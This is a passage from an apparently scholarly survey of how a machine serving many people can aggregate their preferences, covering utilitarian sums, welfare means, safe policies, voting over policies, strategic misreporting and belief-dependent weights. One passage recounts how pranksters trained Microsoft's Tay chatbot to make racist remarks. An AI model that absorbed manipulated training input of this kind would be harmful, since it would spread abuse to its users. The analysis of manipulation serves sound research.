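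Pareto indifference alone does not determine even the signs of the weights. Pitis prefers this weak premise because it allows a group to count a sociopath's preferences negatively. A stronger premise requires the group to prefer one gamble to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) show that the weights are positive under this premise. Once the utility scales are fixed, the weights are also unique if, for each person, there are two gambles between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

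Karni and Weymark derive equal weights by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adding an impartiality axiom. Under this axiom, the group must be indifferent between two gambles if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on the rescaled utilities and everyone else is indifferent. Together with the earlier premises, this leads to an unweighted sum of the rescaled utilities, a rule known as relative utilitarianism.

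The rule treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally important for everyone. Somebody who cares only about the colour of the bus has as much influence as somebody who may lose their home. Karni and Weymark call their way of comparing people a normative judgement, and accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ.

The rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. If A and B are the only policies, each is best for one person and worst for the other, so they tie with a total of 1 each. If we add a policy C with returns of −1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, Ana's new scale puts A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, while Ben's scale stays the same. The totals are now 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so adding a policy that nobody would choose has broken the tie in favor of B. Arrow's last condition was meant to exclude this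 kind of effect. Karni and Weymark work with a fixed list of options, which a machine that keeps discovering new actions does not have.

A designer could instead try to judge directly how much people gain and lose. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who asks which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this means comparing differences in utility, or how much each friend would gain. A sum of utilities needs only such comparisons, because adding a constant to Ben's utility raises the total for every option equally. A rule that helps the worst-off person needs comparisons of utility levels to identify that person.

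Harsanyi thinks we make these judgements by estimating how another person's character, education and experience shape what they enjoy. The estimates will sometimes be wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make the judgements meaningless. He admits that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much pleasure the admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art get from it.

Harsanyi's theorem does not require anyone to compare different people's well-being. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* defends this reading, which was Harsanyi's own, and also denies that comparability follows from the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, and liken adding different people's goods directly to adding lengths and masses. The weights avoid this problem by first converting each person's good into the group's utility. That is enough for the mathematics, but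 a designer who has to choose the weights still needs a reason for choosing them.

### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen objected that the theorem adds up the wrong quantity, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) states it as the claim that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility. Numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles need not measure how well the person's life goes.

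Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ana and Ben a welfare of 4 each, and another gives Ana 9 and Ben 0.

| | Ana's and Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Second policy | 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

With equal weights, a group that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises chooses the first policy, and a utilitarian chooses the second. The group's rule is prioritarian, meaning a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

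The same square root makes each person cautious. Ana would rather have a welfare of 4 for certain than a coin toss between 9 and 0, although the toss has a higher expected welfare of 4.5. If the group treats everyone impartially, its attitude to inequality has to match the attitude to risk that is right for each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this link important whether or not the theorem supports utilitarianism.

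Greaves replies that the objection presupposes an independent scale on which one gain in well-being is, say, exactly twice another, and she doubts that the early utilitarians had one. Whether one box is twice the size of another depends on whether we measure their sides or their volume. She thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate, and that choices among gambles are a reasonable way to make it precise. Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of well-being, because the term had no more definite meaning before. She accepts, however, that the theorem supports only a weighted version of utilitarianism.

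Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer the objection while keeping an independent scale. They start with a utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the utilitarian's welfare measures must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who satisfies the premises then ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the same measures.

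This proof depends mostly on its assumption about gambles. In the square-root example, the utilitarian ranking cannot be extended to gambles in the way the proof assumes, because under the premises the utilitarian would have to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of square roots, which cannot agree everywhere with the sum of welfare. So Fleurbaey and Mongin show that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises must also accept his measure of utility. Someone on Sen's side can answer that a utilitarian should reject the premises when people are cautious about their own welfare.

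The dispute matters for machine design because rewards inferred from people's choices under risk reflect both how much people care about an outcome and how willing they are to gamble on it. Adding up these rewards gives the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, but the claim that this sum measures welfare needs a separate argument.

### Means that favour the worse-off

A designer who wants to protect the worse-off can replace the sum with another formula. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use the power mean, which covers a whole range of formulas with one parameter q:

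W_q = [(u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) / N]^(1/q).

Here u₁ to u_N are the positive utilities of the N members of society in a given state. With q = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As q falls, low utilities count for more. At q = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product), and at q = −∞ the minimum.

| Formula | Utilities (0.9, 0.1) | Utilities (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
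| Mean, q = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| q = ½ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean, q = 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Minimum, q = −∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The unequal state scores higher under the mean, the two states tie at q = ½, and the equal state scores higher under the geometric mean and the minimum. The choice of q is therefore an ethical judgement about how much inequality a higher total can justify.

The choice of formula also depends on how people's utilities can be compared. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the formulas available under different assumptions about this. They require a formula to work for any set of utilities, respect unanimity, treat people alike, and rank any two states without regard to other states.

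| What can be compared between people | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gains and losses | Sum |
| Levels | Minimum or maximum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Sum, minimum or maximum |
| Ratios, such as "Ben is twice as satisfied as Ana" | Every power mean |

The first row extends Arrow's impossibility result to cases where we know exactly how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare different people's scales.

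The geometric mean is less sensitive to units than the last row suggests. If Ben's utilities double, the geometric mean for two people is multiplied by √2 in every state, so the ranking of states stays the same. But the ranking depends on where his utility scale has its zero. Adding 0.5 to Ben's utility in both states of the example changes the geometric means from 0.3 and 0.4 to about 0.73 and 0.6, which reverses the choice.

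### A social MDP

Berdoz and Wattenhofer build these formulas into a social Markov decision process (MDP), intended for decisions such as setting tax rates and public spending. The reward for an action is the expected value of W_q in the next state. They call a machine aligned if it always takes actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of social welfare. Since social welfare is the reward, this sum is an ordinary value function, and standard MDP methods apply.

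Like the step-by-step criterion of Mertens and colleagues, the model scores each state separately and then adds the scores, so it can reject a policy that everyone prefers. Suppose one policy alternates between states that give Ana and Ben utilities of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and another keeps them at (0.3, 0.3). If each state's score is the lower of the two utilities, the alternating policy scores 0.1 at every step and the constant one scores 0.3, so the machine chooses the constant policy. But Ana and Ben would each average 0.55 under the alternating policy. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted returns would be about 5.7 and 5.3, compared with 3 each under the constant policy.

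Pitis's discussion of Harsanyi's theorem explains why such cases arise. If the individual utilities and the group's utility both represent preferences among gambles by expected value, any non-linear formula for combining the individual utilities conflicts with the Pareto premise. For example, both people would choose a coin toss between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) over a certain 0.3 each, but a group utility equal to the lower of the two would rank the coin toss below the certain outcome, because its expected minimum is 0.1.

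Whether this is a flaw in the minimum depends on what a step represents. If Ana and Ben take turns at an unpleasant chore, scoring each day by the reward of whoever is doing it makes little sense. If a step is a decade and a reward of 0.1 means hunger, a society may reasonably refuse to let plenty in the next decade make up for it. A designer who wants to allow turn-taking can use the mean, or add each person's running total to the state.

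### Probably approximately aligned policies

A machine usually cannot find the exact optimum, because it has only an approximate model of society and cannot ask everyone about every possible future. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, from any state, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best any policy could achieve. A designer might set δ to 0.05 and ε to a tenth of the possible range of welfare.

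To construct such a policy, they adapt a planning method called sparse sampling. For each available action, the machine uses its world model to draw a sample of possible next states. It asks a random group of people, the assessors, for their utilities in these states, and averages the values of W_q to estimate the immediate reward. It then draws another sample of next states and repeats the procedure from each of them, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. Finally, it adds up the discounted estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of possible states of society, which may be infinite, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

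The method comes with a guarantee if the world model is accurate enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure its error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let ΔU be the range of the utilities. For every state and action, the divergence of the model from the truth must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²).

With utilities that span a range of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total welfare spans a range of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A tolerance of ε = 1 is a tenth of that range, so the limit is 0.1⁶/8 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If the true probability of an event is 50%, a forecast of 50.02% is close enough, but 50.03% is not. Estimating a single probability with a standard error of 0.025 percentage points takes about four million observations, and no society repeats the same tax reform that many times.

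The planning is just as infeasible. Suppose the world model is perfect, there are only two actions, and social welfare is the ordinary mean. With the same discount factor and tolerance, the theorem's settings require the machine to look at least 64 steps ahead and draw more than 59 billion next states for each action at every step. In a country of ten million people, the assessors would include over 99% of the population.

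The minimum is even harder, because it may depend on just one person. A random group of 1,000 people from a population of a million would miss that person 99.9% of the time. The theorem therefore does not cover the minimum or the maximum.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still produce a good policy. An MDP of this kind normally has an optimal policy, and the theorem adds that a machine could compute a nearly optimal one with a finite amount of sampling. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions.

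### Safe policies

They propose a weaker guarantee for policies whose workings nobody understands, such as one built on a language model. A policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the actions it may take traps society in low welfare. After any such action, the best possible policy from then on must still have an expected discounted welfare of at least ω, a minimum that the designer sets.

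The method works as a filter. The planner estimates the total welfare that would follow each action if every later decision were optimal, and removes the actions whose estimate is below

γω + U_max + α,

where U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for error. The total consists of the next step's welfare, which is at most U_max, and γ times the welfare after that. If the total is at least γω + U_max, the later welfare must be at least ω. The original policy then chooses among the remaining actions, with its probabilities scaled up to add to 1. (The printed formula divides them by the share of probability that the filter removed, which must be a slip for the share that is left.) If no action remains, the machine stops.

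In principle the filter works with a world model of any quality, because a worse model only increases α, but in practice a large margin makes it reject every action. With utilities from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ω = 5, the threshold is 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5 plus the margin, and no action's total can exceed 10. Even with unlimited sampling, a divergence above about 0.001 pushes the threshold past 10. This limit on divergence is about 8,000 times more lenient than the earlier one, and allows a forecast of 52% for an event with a true probability of 50%. It is still very strict for a model of a whole society, and near the limit only almost perfect actions pass.

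A safe policy is not necessarily a good one. Suppose society is stuck at a welfare of 0.1 per step, and a reform would raise it to 0.9 from the next step onwards. Reforming at once is worth 9 in total. Postponing the reform by one step is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, well above 5.5, so the filter allows it if the margin is small enough. The filter will allow it again at every later step. A machine that postpones forever achieves a total welfare of only 1, but it remains safe by this definition because a better future is always available.

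Stopping is also risky. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that society is probably not in a destructive state when the machine stops, since the previous action also had to pass the filter. This reasoning does not cover the machine's first decision, and society will change after the machine stops if nobody sets the tax rates. The probability δ also applies to each decision separately. If δ is 0.01 and errors are independent, the chance of at least one destructive decision in a hundred can be as high as 63%.

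Both guarantees depend on assumptions about people as well as about the model. One is that the population, everyone's utilities and the meaning of the utility scale stay the same over time. Another is that assessors can judge an entire state of society, including states that have never occurred. Their reports must also be comparable in the way the chosen formula requires. Berdoz and Wattenhofer confine the reports to a fixed range, which limits how far Ben can exaggerate, but they note that this does not make his numbers comparable with Ana's.

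They regard the world model as the main practical difficulty. Measuring its accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, so they suggest a cautious estimate instead. This estimate has to come from past data, which are scarcest for policies no government has tried.

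## Can a group choose a policy by voting?

The welfare formulas work only if people's reports are comparable across people. A vote uses only each person's ranking of the options, so nobody has to decide how Ben's 0.6 compares with Ana's 1. In an MDP the options are policies, and a machine given everyone's rewards could in principle rank all policies for each person and apply an ordinary voting rule.

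In practice there are too many policies to list as candidates. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so a problem with 243 states and 6 actions has 6²⁴³ of them, or about 10¹⁸⁹. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gives a way to vote without listing the policies.

### Volume instead of rank

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which here means the long-run share of time the machine spends in each state taking each action. A discounted version works too. These shares determine the policy. If the machine spends 10% of its time in a state taking the first action and 30% in the same state taking the second, it chooses the first a quarter of the time there. The shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the points that meet them form a solid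 with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. Every policy, including those that randomise, has a point in it.

Since expected returns are linear in these shares, the policies that someone likes no more than a given policy π fill a flat-edged slice of the polytope. Alamdari and colleagues use the size of that slice in place of a rank. Fᵢ(π) is the fraction of the polytope's volume that person i likes no more than π. It is 1 for the person's favourite policy and 0 for the worst. Doubling Ben's rewards doesn't change his slices, so this measure avoids the scale problem.

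Four ideas from voting theory carry over:

- Borda count: on a list of m candidates, each person gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, and the highest total wins. With policies, person i gives π a score of Fᵢ(π).
- Approval voting: each person approves every policy for which Fᵢ(π) is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 0.9, people approve a policy that does at least as well as 90% of all policies. With α = 1 they approve only their favourites, which is plurality voting.
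- Quantile fairness: a policy is q-quantile fair if Fᵢ(π) is at least q for everybody. The max-quantile rule looks for the highest possible q.
- Proportional veto core: a group that makes up a share s of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set that fills more than 1 − s of the volume. The core contains the policies that no group can block. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed it in 1981, on the principle that 60% of the people, say, should be able to veto 60% of the options.

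### Two against one

Suppose the machine has one state and two actions. Ana and Ben want the first action and Cara wants the second. A policy is then a number x between 0 and 1, which is how often the machine takes the first action, and the polytope is a line segment of length 1. Ana and Ben each give a policy a score of x, and Cara gives it 1 − x.

The Borda total is x + x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is highest at x = 1. In the veto core, a group can block a policy if its members all prefer a large enough share of the line to it. Ana and Ben are two thirds of the people, so they need to prefer more than a third of the line. They prefer everything above x, so they block any x below 2/3. Cara is one third of the people, so she needs to prefer more than two thirds of the line. She prefers everything below x, so she blocks any x above 2/3. That leaves x = 2/3, plus a short stretch around it if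 the small tolerance ε in the formal definition is counted. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lower of x and 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2.

| Rule | x with two against one | x with 99 against one |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 1 | 1 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Veto core | about 2/3 | about 0.99 |
| Max-quantile | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the Borda count, as under majority rule, the machine never takes Cara's preferred action. Under the veto core, it takes her action a third of the time, which matches her share of the group. Under the max-quantile rule, it takes her action half the time, and would do so even if she faced 99 opponents. This protects a lone dissenter but also gives one person as much weight as everyone else combined. If the machine acts only once, these shares are probabilities, and Cara may well get nothing under any of the rules.

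### Computing the result

To find a policy in the veto core, each of the n people in turn strikes out the policies they like least, removing slightly less than 1/n of the volume. In the example, Ana strikes out everything up to about 1/3, Ben everything from there to about 2/3, and Cara nearly everything above that, which leaves a sliver near 2/3. Alamdari and colleagues adapt an earlier proof from machine learning to show that some policy always remains.

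Quantile fairness also has a guarantee. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity is at least as good as 1/e of all policies (about 37%) for everybody, however many people there are and whatever they want, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. This policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a better one often exists. A program can search for one by guessing a value of q, calculating the return each person would need to reach it, and using linear programming to check whether a single policy gives everybody that much.

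No higher guarantee holds in general, but the published example of this needs a correction. In that example, each person likes a different action. With three people and three actions, taking each action a third of the time is at least as good for each person as 5/9 of all policies, which exceeds the 4/9 bound for a problem of this size. If each person instead dislikes a different action, no policy can guarantee everyone more than 4/9.

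Finding the winning policy can be NP-hard under both plurality and approval voting. Suppose that for every pair of rivals there is a state in which the machine must side with one or the other. A policy is somebody's favourite only if it sides with them every time, so two rivals never share a favourite. Finding the plurality winner then means finding the largest set of people with no rivals among them, a classic hard problem. Even finding a policy whose vote count is within a factor of roughly √n of the highest is NP-hard. Approval voting is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8. For α up to 1/e it is easy, given a way to measure volumes, because a policy that everybody approves always exists.

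Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding a Borda winner is also NP-hard, but they have not proved it. They prove that a q-quantile fair policy earns at least a fraction q of the highest Borda total, since everyone gives it at least q points out of a possible 1. They use mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, to find exact approval winners and approximate Borda winners.

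### Five warehouses

Their experiments concern an inspector who has six actions: visiting one of five warehouses or doing nothing. Each warehouse is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. A visit returns a warehouse to normal and lowers everyone's reward by 1. An incident at an unvisited warehouse lowers the reward of the people who care about it by between 100 and 250, multiplied by a random factor specific to each person. In one scenario, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people care about random subsets of the warehouses.

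The program estimated volumes from 500,000 random policies. The table gives averages over ten random instances, with each person's return rescaled so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. A lower Gini index and a higher geometric mean are better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
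| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The max-quantile rule produced the least inequality, and the Borda count came close. Plurality voting served one person perfectly and ignored almost everyone else.

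The comparison puts the two welfare rules at a disadvantage, because they use the raw returns but are scored on rescaled ones. The random scales make one person's penalties up to 20 times as large as another's in the first scenario and up to 40 times in the second. If these scales are meaningless, the welfare rules are bad, but the experiments leave out a fairer rival, relative utilitarianism, which adds up the rescaled returns. If the scales reflect real stakes, a utilitarian would intend to favour the people with more to lose.

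### Splitting an action in two

Volume depends on how the designer describes the machine's options. If a programmer replaces the first action with two buttons that do the same thing, the set of policies changes from a line to a triangle. Random policies now use the first action more often, so the share of policies with a frequency of at most x falls from x to x². The veto core moves from x = 0.67 to 0.82, which gives Cara's action 18% of the time. If the programmer duplicates Cara's action instead, the core moves to 0.42 and her action gets 58%.

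The Borda winner stays at x = 1 in both cases, but adding a third action that is worth nothing to anybody moves it to x = 2/3. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, considers the ordinary Borda count unreliable because near-copies and inferior options can change its result.

A good reply to the problem of copies is to give every option a size and divide that size whenever the option splits. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose this in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they recommend the Borda count to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as voters. In their example, a person can do nothing about a runaway train, flick a switch or push a man onto the track, and flicking the switch wins. If the switch can go left or right and each counts as an option, doing nothing wins. Dividing the switch's original size between the two options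 restores the first result. The same method works for policies. If the two buttons together get the weight that one had before, the veto core returns to 2/3.

Somebody still has to recognise the copies and decide how much weight a new action deserves. Tarsney (2019) doubts that these weights can be assigned in a natural way. A designer can fix the description before anyone knows who will benefit from it, which makes the result harder to rig but no less arbitrary.

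Another method does not use volume. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a group statement as an MDP in which each action adds a piece of text. It chooses a lottery over finished statements that maximises the product of people's expected utilities. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the product is x × x × (1 − x), which is also highest at x = 2/3. Splitting an action or doubling Ben's rewards does not change this result. But like the geometric mean, this method needs a meaningful zero. If we add 0.5 to Cara's rewards for both actions, the product is highest at x = 1, so her preferred action is never chosen.

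### Strength of preference

Volume also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one policy to another. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives an example with two people and two actions. The first person gets 1 from the first action and 0.99 from the second, while the other gets 0 and 1. Always taking the second action would therefore give both people nearly the most they can get. The veto core and the max-quantile rule instead select a policy that takes each action half the time, which raises the first person's return by 0.005 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The paper's reason for accepting an equal split is that having a say matters regardless of the reward it brings.

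The scale problem provides a stronger defence of voting. Someone with rewards of 1 and 0.99 makes the same choices as someone with rewards of 1 and 0, so a machine that has only watched the first person can't tell whether their preference is mild or strong. But when a designer has comparable information about people's stakes, voting discards it. Computational difficulty doesn't justify discarding it, because *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) shows that policies with the lowest social cost can be found by convex programs over the same occupancy measures, provided the cost formula is convex.

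Tarsney objects, conversely, that the Borda count turns mere rankings into quantities. This objection also applies to the version that uses volumes. Suppose there are ten actions, and Ana wants one of them and gets nothing from the rest. A policy that takes her action half the time already does better for her than 99.8% of all policies, so the remaining half of her possible gain is worth only 0.2% of her points, however strongly she feels about it. Scoring policies this way pushes the Borda count towards compromise, which may be why its results in the warehouses were nearly as equal as those of the max-quantile rule.

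### Dishonest votes

So far, everyone has ranked the options honestly, but voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose ten voters have the rankings from a hiring example in *Moral Uncertainty*. Three rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. The Borda totals are 10 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, so C wins. If the first three voters pretend to prefer B to A, the totals become 7, 12 and 11, so B wins instead of C, their last choice. This problem doesn't arise when someone weighs moral theories, because there are no voters to misreport the rankings. For actual elections, MacAskill told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, that the Schulze method, another voting system, is better and much less open to such tactics.

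No rule removes the problem entirely. A procedure is called straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, with three or more possible outcomes, a straightforward procedure that doesn't use chance must be a dictatorship. In 1978 he proved that, under a technical condition, a straightforward procedure that uses chance must be a random mixture of procedures in which one person decides and procedures that allow only two outcomes. A majority vote between two options therefore avoids the problem. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) let drivers at a junction vote every five seconds on the traffic light's goal. When the vote is between two goals and the majority wins, no driver has a reason to lie about that choice.

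Another straightforward method is to draw a name at random and follow that person's favourite policy. With Ana, Ben and Cara, this method takes the first action two thirds of the time, as the veto core does. But it misses compromises. If one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle action has the highest total value but is never chosen.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a machine trained by k people who compare its outputs. They show that, in the worst case, any method that makes honesty the best strategy achieves no more than 1/k of the highest possible average welfare, or a tenth with ten people. Methods without this protection can do even worse, because one person can ruin the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including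 that person, cares about.

A partial remedy is to estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature and use the median, together with cautious estimates. Someone whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. A small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as people supply more comparisons, and welfare approaches the optimum as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that policies can vary each feature independently. This assumption fails whenever more of one thing means less of another, as with the inspector's time.

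Alamdari and colleagues expect an impossibility result like Gibbard's to hold for votes on policies. They suggest that lying would be difficult in practice if the machine inferred rewards from behaviour, because to get a better policy, a liar would have to work out how their actions would affect the inferred rewards and how those rewards would affect the vote.

### Demonstrations that cost something

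Work on multi-principal assistance games gives some reason to doubt that a group can choose a policy by voting. These games extend assistance games, in which a machine serves one person, to a machine that acts for several people whose rewards it does not know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) introduced them at a workshop in July. A December paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) developed the results.

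In one version, people demonstrate what they want, and the machine pools the demonstrations and finds a reward function whose optimal behaviour matches their average. Suppose Ana wants the machine to spend 60% of its time on cleaning, and Ben's demonstration spends 20%. If Ana demonstrates 60%, the average is 40%. If she demonstrates 100%, the average is the 60% she wants. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a program can compute the best false demonstration in polynomial time, and the computation took very little time in a small grid world. The proof covers this learning method and not votes by volume, but it shows that learning from behaviour does not by itself stop people from gaining by misrepresenting what they want.

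What can discourage lying is that demonstrations have consequences of their own. If Ana really has to clean all day to make her point, she pays for the exaggeration. In the model, each person maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the machine does afterwards),

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to them. With β = 0, the demonstration is an ordinary vote.

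Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4. She therefore gains 0.07 by lying if her vote affects only the result. If β = 1, she must also accept her second choice instead of her first during the demonstration. She loses 0.1 that way, more than she gains, so she votes honestly. Across all possible preferences in this election, the share open to manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

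A large enough β removes the incentive to lie. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and the task has one step, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least β and gains at most M, so they never benefit from lying when β is above M. Fickinger and colleagues state the same bound for longer tasks, but the gain over T steps can reach T × M, so β has to exceed T × M. If rewards can be fractions, the required β also grows as a person's best and second-best options get closer, because lying then sacrifices very little reward.

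These conditions are hard to meet. The July paper considers people who demonstrate repeatedly before the machine acts once. With rewards below 1 and a gap of at least 0.1 between each person's best and second-best options, its guarantee for plurality voting requires more than 20 demonstrations from each person. If the machine acts a thousand times, a successful lie gains a thousand times as much reward, and the guarantee requires proportionally more demonstrations. It therefore suits settings where people still do most of the work themselves better than those where a machine learns briefly and then acts alone for years.

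The penalty for misleading the machine also has to come from the preferences it is meant to learn. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from messages sent from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That may be true, but an employer's disapproval punishes sincere unpopular opinions as well as pranks, so people might hide what they really want.

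Even an honest demonstration may reveal only a person's favourite action, which is not enough to find a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure in which the machine carries out a person's chosen action only if that person has not chosen it before. People who prefer rewards sooner then choose actions in order of preference, so the machine learns their full rankings. In the worst case, the best possible total welfare is larger than what this procedure achieves by a factor that grows like √(M log M), where M is now the number of actions. For 100 actions, the factor is about 21 times a constant that the proof does not specify.

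## What if people differ in their beliefs or their patience?

A machine that adds up people's expected returns with fixed weights relies on them expecting the same consequences from a policy and discounting the future at the same rate, but groups often do neither. Two governments that share a machine may disagree about what it will encounter. Spouses may differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man has an expected remaining lifetime about 50% longer than his, which gives her more reason to save.

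### A bet on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a machine that serves several principals (people, companies or states) that have different models of the world. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

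If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

No fixed weights make the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it is one colour and to Bob if it is the other. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has 1 − r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to him scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Splitting scores highest when r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but Bob would still never get more than half.

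Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to move. Suppose each principal judges policies by their own beliefs. A policy is then Pareto-optimal for the group if and only if, for some starting weights, it maximises the following sum at every step:

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B].

P_A(observations) is the prior probability, under Alice's model, of the machine's observations given its actions. E_A[U_A] is her expected utility under the same model, updated on those observations. The machine therefore uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) had already derived a version of this rule.

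If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio of her weight to his to 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. If they had each been only 60% sure, giving her the whole cake would score 18, so the robot would split it. They would both prefer splitting in advance too, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

The proof treats the disagreement as the machine's own uncertainty. It supposes a weighted coin toss that the machine cannot see. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same holds for Bob. A policy's expected utility in this combined problem is the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect from it, so the best policy is Pareto-optimal for them. The weights change over time because Bayes' rule updates the probability of heads after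 each observation. If Alice and Bob have the same model of the world, each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The factors multiply, so a few observations can be decisive. After three independent surprises like the red cake, Alice's weight would be 9³ = 729 times Bob's. If something happens that a principal's model ruled out, that principal permanently loses all influence.

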